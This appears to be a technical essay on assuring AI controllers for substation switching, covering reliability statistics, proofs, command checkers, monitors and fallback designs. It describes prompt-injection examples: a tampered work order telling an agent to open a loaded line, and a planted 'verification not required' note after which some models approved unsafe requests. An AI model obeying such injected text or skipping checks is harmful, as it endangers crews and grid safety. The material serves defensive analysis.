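Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that an observer who starts with no view of the failure rate and sees t₀ failure-free hours should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). For this observer, a fleet that has just completed its first failure-free year has an even chance of completing a second.

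Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined failures from the testing of a command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, but those that rarely cause failures stay hidden. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

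In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for a single failure was 114 years. The paper also extrapolated the rate at which testers had removed bugs from six experimental programs. One program would have needed 23 bugs removed to be reliable enough, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years.

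Butler and Finelli point out that a system needs far less testing time if it receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than real time. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that received one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, and one that received one input a month would need 16 days. They set such systems aside because they were interested in flight controls, but planned switching also has infrequent inputs. The 3,400 substation-years needed for SIL 3 contain about 340,000 switching sequences. If each simulated sequence took ten minutes and a developer ran 100 simulators at once, the whole set would take 24 days.

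The number of tests is therefore probably not the obstacle to this use of AI. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt was now about the test harness, which imitates the system's surroundings, and the oracle, which judges whether each result is right. Running 340,000 simulations without a failure puts an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator.

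### What the bound takes for granted

The IEC lets engineers add up experience from several sites only if all of them run an identical version of the software in similar conditions, with an effective system for reporting failures. Ladkin considers the IEC guidance inadequate and sets stricter conditions. Future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, the software must start each run from a known state, and somebody must have noticed every failure. He describes a developer who was certain that a program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

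For substations, similar conditions are hard to claim from a short trial at many sites. Five hundred substations observed for one year experience only one year's weather, and if they are in the same region, much the same storms. The 3/n formula treats those 500 substation-years as equivalent to 500 years at one site. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020, and 500 copies would all have failed on that same day.

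Language-model agents that keep notes between jobs are hard to start from a known state. One false note, such as "the spare feeder is disconnected", could cause errors in the next ten jobs, and those errors would not be independent. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between failures can in the worst case produce dangerously optimistic claims. A utility could wipe the notes after every job, but the agent would lose anything useful it had learned about the site.

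Noticing every failure may be the hardest condition to meet. Ladkin insists that a failure counts even if something masks it and no harm results. For example, the controller could issue a clearance with a gap in its boundary, and the crew could finish unharmed because nobody happened to energise the circuit beyond the gap. The log would show a successful job. If an interlock blocked a bad command, the log might also show no harm, although the controller had failed.

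The log also has to record the type of failure, because wrongly refusing a safe step is a nuisance, while wrongly allowing an unsafe one can kill. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the equivalent problem for a vehicle's safety monitor and found that logs without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. They also point out that when a monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it. Reconstructing this for 50,000 switching jobs would bring back much of the labour that the utility hoped to save. The utility could check a random sample instead, but 2,000 jobs without a failure would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 670.

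Daniels and Tudor make the more basic objection that software should not be assigned a failure rate at all, because it does not corrode or wear out and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. The usual reply is that failures are random from the user's point of view, because nobody knows when the circumstances that trigger a fault will arise. The objection is even weaker for a language model that uses random sampling, because the model can fail on one run and succeed on the next with identical inputs. The practical warnings about hidden state and changing surroundings still apply in full to such a model.

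### How updates undermine the record

Daniels and Tudor also list the condition that the count restarts from zero after any software change unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. If the developer of the AI model releases a new version every six months, each version runs for about 2.2 million hours on the 500 substations before it is replaced, which supports a limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The record would never support a claim above SIL 1, however many years the utility operated without a failure.

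Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how likely a new system is to fail when an assessor believes it is no worse than the old one. If the old system fails with a known probability p and the assessor has confidence c in that belief, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − p)c. For an old controller that failed once in 100,000 sequences and 99% confidence in the update, that is about one in 100. The formula assumes that if the new version is worse, it fails every time, which a few tests would soon rule out. But nearly all the risk comes from doubt about the update, and a longer record for the old version does not reduce that doubt.

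Their other result is that even an assessor who is certain the new version is better should not simply carry over the old version's estimate and add new tests to it. Suppose the old controller was either nearly perfect or failed one time in ten, and nobody knew which. A thousand clean tests of it would rule out the higher failure rate. If the update improved that rate to one in a thousand, the new controller would still pass a thousand tests 37% of the time, so passing them would be weaker evidence that it is nearly perfect.

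Repairs after a failure raise the same problem. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites Littlewood and Wright's 1997 finding that, when software fails a test and is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to start a new record. For one failure in n sequences, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n. This rule is sensible for a one-line correction, but for a neural network, assuming the fix changed nothing may be too optimistic because retraining can have side effects.

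A utility could avoid most of this by freezing the model for years, at the price of known faults and drift.

### Adding evidence from outside the tests

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that testing can support a very low failure rate only if the assessor already has strong reasons to expect one. Later researchers have tried to take such reasons into account without exaggerating them. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the controller fails less than once in a million sequences". The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement and updates it with the test results.

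After 50,000 sequences without a failure, the most pessimistic assumption for the remaining 10% is a failure rate of about one in 46,000, because a much worse controller would probably have failed during the tests and a much better one would fail less often. The expected failure rate is then about one in 560,000, roughly eleven times lower than the one in 50,000 that an assessor with no prior opinion would reach. If the assessor starts only 50% sure, the expected rate is about one in 150,000.

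Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how to build on this in stages. If a utility is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and the system then runs for n hours without failure, the utility can reasonably expect about 10n more failure-free hours. A utility could start with ten substations, which run for roughly 10⁵ hours a year, and would need about 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing first. The first year's experience would then support a larger deployment in the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises this "bootstrapping" when it relies only on accumulated experience, and early users do bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the risk is acceptable at every stage if the initial confidence is justified.

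It is hard to see where that confidence would come from for an AI controller. In aviation it comes from engineers who understand the design in detail, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning. Rueß and Burton (2022) similarly argue in *Safe AI* that safety engineering has relied on complete specifications and on predictable behaviour as the basis for testing, and that AI systems provide neither. A supplier's good record helps only a little. By a formula in the 1993 paper, an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees all ten of a supplier's earlier products succeed should still put the chance that the next one falls short at one in twelve.

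### Proving that an interlock works

Strong prior confidence is easier to justify for conventional interlocks, because engineers can prove properties of their logic. The usual technique is model checking. An engineer describes the switches and interlock logic as a set of states and possible moves between them, and writes a safety rule, such as "no earth switch closes while a disconnector connects it to a live busbar", in formal notation. A program then checks every reachable state and either confirms that the rule holds in all of them or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it.

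A circuit with one breaker, three disconnectors and one earth switch has 1,024 possible states if each device can be open, closed, moving or faulty. Twenty such circuits have about 10⁶⁰, too many to list. Model checkers avoid listing them by representing large sets of states as single formulas, and engineers can also verify one circuit at a time.

Model checking is good at finding timing errors. Suppose a command to close an earth switch arrives while an operator's command to close the adjacent disconnector is still in transit. The interlock detects that the disconnector is open and permits the earth switch to move. Both then close, causing a short circuit to earth, even though each interlock check was correct when it was made. Testers might never try the two commands within the same second, but a model checker will cover that case, provided the model includes the time a disconnector takes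 to move.

Engineers can also allow the model's position signals to be wrong. The rule will then usually fail, because the logic cannot protect people when it relies on a false signal, and the counterexample shows which signal needs an independent check.

### Proving limits on a neural network

Engineers can sometimes prove limits on a neural network's behaviour as well. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) covers networks that replace a standard calculation of the cheapest generator settings that keep every voltage and line within its limits. Penalising violations during training makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. To verify a network, engineers look for the worst violation that any input in a stated range could cause.

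The exact method relies on the simplicity of the ReLU, the most common artificial neuron, which outputs its input x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If x always lies between −M and M, a yes-or-no variable b can describe the neuron's output y with four linear conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mb and y ≤ x + M(1 − b). Setting b to 1 forces y to equal x, and setting b to 0 forces y to be zero. Writing every neuron this way turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which good solvers exist. A solver can find, for example, the greatest load the network would place on a transformer rated at 40 MVA. If the answer is 39 MVA, no input in the range can cause an overload. If it is 41 MVA, the engineers know that the worst case is an overload of 1 MVA.

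The main difficulty is the size of the neural network. Three layers of 100 neurons need 300 yes-or-no variables, which have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Solvers can discard most of these in large groups, but the computation can still grow very quickly. A line's loading in MVA also depends on the squares of its real and reactive power, which makes the problem nonlinear and often intractable. The 2025 paper describes exact methods as typically limited to moderately sized neural networks, verified after training and under linear constraints.

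A faster method called CROWN bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. The bounds are always valid but can be loose, so CROWN may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. The paper's contribution is to include worst-case guarantees in training, so that the network learns to reduce its worst violation as well as its average one.

Mathematical proof could help with a small network that balances load between transformers. It is harder to apply to a language-model agent that plans switching, because the agent has billions of weights and there is no obvious way to state the range of its inputs. Engineers can specify every load from 0 to 43 MVA, but not everything a crew might report by radio.

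### Proving the checker instead

Engineers can instead leave the AI model unproved and put a small conventional program between it and the switches. They prove that this program correctly checks each command against the switching rules. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of separately assured guard, which allows strong assurance of the whole system with only weak assumptions about the AI.

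A result on the "probability of perfection" shows how to combine the two kinds of evidence. If the controller issues a dangerous command in at most 6 × 10⁻⁵ of sequences, and there is at most a 1% chance that the checker has any fault, the chance that a dangerous command gets through in a given sequence is at most the product, 6 × 10⁻⁷. For the 500 substations, this means at most one dangerous command getting through in about 33 years, instead of three a year. The multiplication is valid because a perfect checker never fails, however hard the situation. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be wrong, since a situation that causes one program to fail often causes the other to fail too. The calculation also assumes that the assessor's doubts about the controller and the checker are unrelated.

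The proof of the checker also remains valid after an update to the AI model, because the checker has not changed. The controller's failure rate still has to be established again, but with the checker in place it does not have to be extremely low.

A command checker improves safety only when a command breaks a written rule and the checker has accurate information. Swapped SCADA labels, for example, could defeat even a perfect checker. A checker that can only block commands also can't help when the controller fails to restore supply to a hospital.

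### The case for mathematical guarantees

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, wants proof to have a much larger role. He directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. He argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for a grid. Tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible situations, and disasters come from combinations that nobody tried, such as a transformer overheating in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Patching each fault that testers find can create another. For example, a rule that prevents a power station from shutting down when demand is high might also prevent a necessary emergency shutdown.

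Under one proposal, experts would use AI to help them write safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage or a number of minutes of backup power, as equations. A general AI system would then produce a narrow controller for one grid and a proof that the controller keeps every quantity within its limits. A separate proof checker would verify the proof before anyone deploys the controller. After deployment, monitoring would check that the real grid still matches the proof's assumptions.

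Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the controller, because a false proof would fail the check, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. AI systems have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so finding one is probably a smaller obstacle than it was in June 2025. Grids are a promising place to try this because engineers already use equations for power flow every day. Proofs also address the two problems that statistics handles worst. They cover rare combinations before they happen, and after an update the developer can produce a new proof instead of collecting another seven years of clean running.

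The main objection is that a proof covers only the model of the grid. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a proof about software applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match reality. Bridge builders allow for such a mismatch by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires. Littlewood and Strigini could see no general equivalent for software, because it has no clear measure of stress. Dalrymple accepts that the guarantee holds only where the controller's surroundings are consistent with the model, which is why he includes the monitoring.

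Monitoring can catch a mismatch only in something it measures. If a contractor has connected a temporary generator that is missing from the drawings, the proof that a transformer is isolated will still be valid, but the transformer may be live. Voltages elsewhere in the substation could all look normal.

No controller can maintain supply if lightning disables both transformers at a substation, so a proof about supply has to assume a condition such as "no more than one transformer fails at a time". Estimating how often that condition is false requires statistics. Some requirements, such as Bonneville's instruction to stop when there is any reason to believe that a step is improper, have no mathematical formulation. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

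Dalrymple's approach would still be useful if it achieved less than he hopes. A proof turns the general worry that an AI controller might do something dangerous into a list of assumptions that people can check. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Utilities could start by counting how often crews find a switch, label or connection that differs from the drawings. If that happened on one job in 2,000, a proof that relied on the drawings could not by itself show that the risk was much below one in 2,000 on any job where such a difference could be dangerous. The voltage detector and the portable earths would have to provide the rest of the protection.

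## Detecting and containing a failed AI controller

Testing and proof can make a dangerous command less likely, but they cannot rule one out. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) attributes the remaining gap to causes such as incomplete models and changing conditions, and recommends separate checks that run while the system operates. A safety case for removing operators therefore has to show that a failure will be detected in time, and that it will do little harm if it is not.

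### How the controller can fail

The simplest failure is no output, which happens when the program crashes, the computer loses power or the link to the substation drops. Late output can do more damage, because conditions may have changed since the controller chose the command. In the earlier example, a crew worked on transformer T1 while T2 carried the whole load. A command to move some of that load elsewhere is useful at six in the evening, but if it arrives at eight, T2 may already have overheated and tripped.

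Plausible but wrong output is harder to detect, because a mistaken command to open T2's breaker looks just like a correct command to open T1's. Drift can produce such errors gradually, without anyone changing the model. For example, a load forecast's error might rise from 2% to 10% after a data centre connects to the network or thousands of homes install heat pumps.

An attacker may also manipulate the controller's inputs. False measurements can make an overloaded line look lightly loaded. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means planting text in a document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order containing an instruction for an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code.

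Finally, the same error can occur at many substations at once. Operators normally run the grid to survive the loss of any single large component, so one wrongly opened breaker rarely causes a wide blackout. But five hundred copies of the same model could open hundreds of breakers in an afternoon, perhaps after a faulty update.

### Timing checks and circuit laws

A heartbeat is a signal that a controller sends at regular intervals, perhaps once a second. If the signal stops, a simple timer raises an alarm. A timer can also reject any command that misses its deadline. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents that respond to faults in industrial plants, with a time limit on the whole response. If the agents find no safe plan in that time, the plant's safety system takes control.

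Timing checks are cheap and easy to test, but they detect only missing or late signals. A controller that is opening the wrong breaker can still send its heartbeat signal on time. If a separate program sends the heartbeat, the check can even miss a frozen AI model, because that program may keep running. The heartbeat should therefore contain something that only a working model could produce, such as its latest load forecast.

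Circuit laws allow a check on the measurements, because the current flowing into a busbar must equal the current flowing out. Suppose T1's breaker reads "open", T2 is supplying 900 amps and the outgoing circuits are drawing 1,800. The other 900 amps must be coming from somewhere, so T1's breaker is probably still closed. Across a whole network, a program called a state estimator finds the voltages that best fit all the measurements and flags any measurement that fits badly.

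Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this kind of check on a simulated distribution network with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of the solar units export more power, and a conventional program had to reject it if the voltage would rise too high. When the records showed the wrong position for a switch, the program detected that the measurements did not match the records. It then rejected every request, safe or unsafe, and would have continued to do so until somebody corrected the record.

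A check based on circuit laws is least useful for the equipment that the crew is about to touch, because that equipment is already out of service. Once T1's breakers are open, no current flows through T1 whether its disconnectors are fully open, half open or closed, so the current doesn't show their position.

### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

Another kind of monitor measures how far each input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when the distance is too great. It can catch unusual combinations of load, weather and equipment outages, as well as drift if engineers keep comparing inputs against the original data. If they refresh the reference data every month, the monitor may miss drift because the reference changes along with the grid.

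A test for unfamiliar conditions can raise false alarms and can also miss dangerous inputs. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, searched for inputs that would make a neural network break a voltage limit on a small simulated power network. Starting from 100,000 states, they found eight, six and five such inputs for three configurations of the network. The neural network behaved safely on very similar inputs, so a test for unfamiliar conditions would probably have missed all 19.

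For some tasks it is better to compare the controller's predictions with what happened. A load forecast can be checked against the actual load every evening, and a growing error is good evidence of drift. This does not work for the boundary of a work permit, because a gap in it usually leaves no trace in the records.

A utility could also run two models from different developers and raise an alarm when they disagree. This would catch errors that only one model makes, including most of those introduced by one developer's update. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of different models are generally more reliable than single ones, but they know of no feasible way to show that the models' failures are independent. Xia cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, in which independently written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.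 If two language models read the same outdated drawing, they will probably agree, and the alarm will not sound.

The controller also needs a rule for what to do when its models disagree. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. For planned switching, the controller can do nothing until the models agree, but it cannot wait when a transformer is overheating.

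### Simulating a command before execution

A conventional program can calculate what a command would do to the grid and block the command if the result would break a limit. Rafy tested this on a standard model grid with 14 buses and 20 lines and transformers. A scripted source stood in for a compromised language model and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. Checking the format of each command stopped none of them, because all were correctly formatted. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the instructions let 210 through. Simulating each command let none through and usually took less than half a millisecond.

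That result is weaker than it looks, because the same calculation decided which commands counted as unsafe and which to block. Rafy therefore ran a second experiment in which the real grid differed from the model. When the real line ratings were 5% lower than the model's, the check accepted 10% of the unsafe commands. At 20% lower, it accepted 30%. With random errors of up to 20% in the measured loads, it accepted only about 6%, because errors in different places partly cancelled out. A 20% error in a rating is quite possible. If T2 has a broken cooling fan, it might safely carry 32 MVA instead of 40, and a simulation using the old figure would approve a load of 34.

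Simulation also covers only the events someone included in it. *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies* (2026) points out that operators often leave out failures of a substation's own equipment. Before the European grid split in two in January 2021, the coupler joining two busbars at the Ernestinovo substation was heavily loaded. Moving one line to the other busbar would have relieved the coupler and prevented the cascade. Rafy's check also looked at one command at a time, so it could not detect a series of commands that are each acceptable but together leave no spare capacity.

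### When the check relies on the same data

With unaltered data, the checking program in Xia's experiment approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. When Xia falsified the data reported by the solar units, the program approved 95% of the unsafe requests. The false values were consistent enough to pass the tests for bad measurements.

Widening the safety margin worked poorly. Keeping the voltage 0.5% below the limit still let through 71% of the unsafe requests and blocked half of the safe ones. A 1% margin let through only 22% of the unsafe requests but blocked every safe one. Rereading the solar units' measurements made almost no difference because the same false values came back.

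Xia got better results by adding voltage readings from up to four customer meters that the attacker did not control, at the points where the simulation predicted the largest rise. The program then approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of the safe ones, but every request in the test was close to the voltage limit, and Xia expects few rejections further from it. The program had to use the new readings to recalculate the voltage directly. When Xia fed them into the overall state estimate instead, the false data largely outweighed them, and the program approved 32% of the unsafe requests, against 8% for the direct check at a comparable setting.

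An attacker who designs false data to defeat the new check succeeds more often. The first version failed badly against such attacks because one of its inputs came from the solar units. After Xia replaced that input with the operator's own settings, 20% of unsafe requests got through. The meters also depended on the utility's records. If the records assigned a solar unit to the wrong one of the three phases, the meter readings could be assigned wrongly too, and the improved check approved 12% of the unsafe requests.

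Xia also gave the decision to three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models could choose whether to consult the independent meters, and did so in at least 89% of cases. Across 174 unsafe requests with false data, none of their decisions broke the voltage limit. Xia then added a note to the request data saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. A compulsory check outside the models would have blocked all three approvals.

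In a follow-up, Xia offered Haiku and Sonnet the checking program as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%. Making it compulsory did not reduce the number of violations, nearly all of which the checker had approved. A safety case should still make the check compulsory, because the experiment tried only one injected note on one developer's models, and an attacker can try many notes.

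### Checking the effect afterwards

The last chance to detect a failure comes after the command is carried out. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that runs each plan in a simulated copy of the network, assesses the whole network afterwards and undoes any plan that made it worse. On a real grid, only some commands can be undone. If opening a breaker overloads a neighbouring line, the line takes minutes to heat up, so closing the breaker again may be enough. Closing an earth switch onto a live busbar causes an immediate short circuit, and reopening the switch cannot reverse the damage.

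Xia's improved check included a cautious version of this idea. It first applied a quarter or a half of the requested increase and compared the change in voltage with the prediction. When a solar unit was recorded on the wrong phase, this trial step alone cut approvals of unsafe requests from 42% to 21%. It did almost nothing against false data from the solar units, because the predicted change was still about right.

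A breaker cannot be partly closed, but the controller can order the steps of a switching job so that it can check the first one before continuing. For example, it could open T1's low-voltage breaker first and confirm that T2 has picked up the expected load. If the load on T2 does not change, the controller has probably opened the wrong breaker or the records are wrong, and it can still reverse the step.

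### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one command in 1,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 99% of unsafe commands while raising a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 unsafe ones and raises false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

If the fleet's 50,000 switching sequences a year, across 500 substations, contain ten commands each, the monitor would miss five unsafe commands a year and raise about 15 alarms a day, about 14 of them false. This is why CISA advises owners to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. Operators in a control room would soon learn to dismiss the alarms, but without operators, an automatic system has to respond to all of them.

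Even if a monitor caught every unsafe command, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000 before half the alarms were correct. Requiring two monitors with the original false-alarm rate to agree would raise the share of correct alarms to about 91%, but only if their false alarms were independent, and the pair would miss about twice as many unsafe commands as one monitor.

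Whether a 9% monitor is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Fourteen false alarms a day across 500 substations may be tolerable if each one postpones routine maintenance by an hour, but a false alarm that stops the controller from relieving an overloaded transformer is a hazard. Alarms are also likely to cluster in storms and heatwaves, when conditions are unusual and postponing a command is most dangerous.

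### Barriers that the controller cannot change

Relays will disconnect a short circuit even if the controller caused it, as long as the controller has not disabled them. Modern relays accept new settings over a network, and planned work sometimes requires switching a protection function off. An AI controller doing the operators' job would therefore sometimes have a legitimate reason to change relay settings or disable protection. Engineers could restrict it to a few approved groups of settings and add a timer that restores the normal ones.

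An interlock that runs as software on the control centre's servers may share an update, an administrator's password or a database with the AI controller, while logic wired into the substation does not. Many interlocks have a maintenance override, which the AI controller should not be able to access.

Limits on the controller's authority reduce the harm from commands that no relay or interlock will stop. Rafy's agent could only change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a limited share of the load, or do nothing. It had no credentials for the equipment, so every command had to pass through the checking program. A utility could also limit which devices the controller may operate and how often. Two operations of each breaker, one to open it and one to close it, are enough for most planned jobs. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a planning guide from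 Idaho National Laboratory, grades uses of AI into four levels of consequence and has utilities choose safeguards to match.

A limit that is sensible for one substation may be far too loose for the fleet. If each controller may disconnect up to 20 MVA of customers, 500 controllers with the same fault could disconnect 10,000 MVA, roughly the output of ten large generating units. A program outside the AI model therefore has to count operations across all sites. Limits also hinder recovery after a storm, when restoring supply can take dozens of operations in an hour. A utility would have to relax the limit just as the controller was working in the least familiar conditions.

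### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture is the standard design for replacing an untrusted controller while the plant keeps running. It combines a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to attempts to test new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. A well-known related system stops some fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

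Deciding when to switch from the neural network to the simple controller is difficult, because if the monitor waits too long, the simple controller cannot recover. Damare and colleagues solved this for a solar unit's voltage with a function called a barrier certificate, h, which is negative in every unsafe state. They prove that h can never fall through zero while the simple controller is running, so a system that starts with h positive stays safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor estimates what h will be one step later if it accepts the neural network's proposed action, and subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate. The simple controller takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state is so close to the edge of the permitted range that the error limit might no longer hold.

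The team tested the design on an industrial real-time simulator. A deliberately bad controller pushed the voltage steadily up towards a limit 3% above normal. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched controllers after 127 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have crossed the limit. The 19 inputs that defeated the neural network all led to a violation when it ran alone, but none did with the monitor in place. During normal operation the monitor never intervened, and the neural network settled the voltage in about two-thirds of the time the simple controller took.

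The proof assumed equations without noise, and in the experiment the design protected only one voltage and received correct measurements. Within those limits, it suits voltage control at a substation, where the conventional regulator could serve as the simple controller.

Switching is much harder to protect in this way. A voltage drifts towards its limit, but closing an earth switch onto a live busbar is disastrous at once, so the monitor has to act before the command is carried out. There is also no simple controller that can plan a safe way to restore supply after a storm, and a utility that had one would have little need for AI. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence actions may need designs with a fallback and conditions for manual control, but for many switching tasks the only conventional fallback is to stop.

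In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid having to prove the fallback controller safe in advance by checking its plans while the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the same general approach, in which the system can always return to the most recent plan that passed the check. An AI controller could similarly be required to supply a complete plan for returning to a stable arrangement before each switching step. Conventional software would check and store the plan, and carry it out if the controller failed.

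A bad controller can still perform badly when its unsafe commands are blocked. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a program that simulated each action of a learned controller and replaced those that would overload a line. On a 14-bus grid, over 30 runs of at most 200 steps, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps without the program and 188 with it. An agent labelled "random safe", which apparently chose at random from the permitted actions, lasted only 102. Some of the protected runs still ended early, since their average was below 200 steps.

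The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. In the traditional design, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. They instead retrain the neural network while the simple controller is running, then let the network take over again. Damare and colleagues did the same, and with a long enough delay before the return, the retrained network handled all 19 of the inputs it had previously failed on. Retraining would improve an AI controller, but it would also have a serious drawback, since the safety case would no longer describe the model in service.

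### What the fallback should do at each stage

No single state is safe for a whole substation, so "stop" has to mean something different at each stage of a job. For the work on T1, the fallback might behave as follows.

| Stage when the controller fails | What the fallback does | How long that stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| No breaker has moved | Cancels the job and leaves both transformers in service | Indefinitely, apart from ordinary faults |
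| T1's breakers are open, its disconnectors have not moved | Closes T1's breakers again in a fixed order | Indefinitely, once T1 carries load |
| A disconnector has stopped partway | Blocks all further switching and calls a crew | Until the load exceeds T2's 40 MVA |
| The crew holds a permit | Keeps every device on the boundary blocked, and disconnects customers if T2 becomes overloaded | As long as the crew needs |
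| The crew has returned the permit | Keeps T1 disconnected until a person on site confirms that the earths are off | Until the load exceeds T2's 40 MVA |

If the evening load reached 43 MVA while the crew was at work, the fallback would have to disconnect at least 3 MVA of customer load. A conventional program can do that if engineers have listed in advance which circuits to disconnect, leaving out the hospital. The fallback should also determine which stage the job has reached from the permit register and the switch positions, because the AI model's own notes may be wrong.

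### Isolation, updates and a fleet-wide halt

CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving the system persistent access back in. That suits an AI system that only gives advice, but an AI controller has to send commands in. The best a utility can do is provide one path that accepts only commands on the approved list. The relays, interlocks and voltage regulators must keep working when somebody cuts that path, so they cannot depend on the AI controller's computers.

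Cutting the connection to a substation contains an intruder who has taken over the model, but it also prevents anyone from sending a halt command to a controller inside. Each site therefore needs a local rule that starts the fallback when contact is lost.

Staggered updates make it less likely that every substation will have the same error at once. A utility might install a new version at ten substations for a month before installing it at the rest. This works well for gross errors, but ten substations carry out only about 83 switching sequences in a month. If the update made one sequence in 1,000 dangerous, the trial would have about an 8% chance of including a dangerous one. With the update at all 500 sites, the error would occur about once a week. Replaying recorded jobs through the new version and permanently keeping the old version on half of the fleet would both help. An error triggered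 by a date or a storm could still affect every site running the same version.

A fleet-wide halt stops every AI controller from issuing new commands. If every alarm triggered it, the 15 alarms a day would keep the fleet permanently stopped. A better trigger would be several similar failures at different substations within an hour. The halt is also a hazard, because an attacker who could send it would stop 500 controllers at once. Every site's fallback therefore has to be tolerable for hours, after which people have to run 500 substations by hand.

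### Multiplying the barriers

Engineers can combine these barriers in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities of unlikely causes when any one of them is enough to produce the event.

Suppose that the AI controller issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 commands (10⁻³). An interlock fails to block one unsafe command in 1,000 (10⁻³), and a monitor misses one in ten (10⁻¹). If the three failures are independent, the probability that an unsafe command takes effect is

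10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷.

At 500,000 commands a year, this is one in 20 years for the whole fleet.

Now suppose that 1% of unsafe commands are caused by a false switch position. A contact has stuck, so a closed disconnector reads as open. The AI controller chooses its command from that reading, and the interlock and the monitor use the same reading to approve it. All three fail together, with a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The other 99% of unsafe commands still face two independent barriers and contribute about 10⁻⁷. The total is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the first answer, so five unsafe commands a year get past both barriers instead of one in 20 years.

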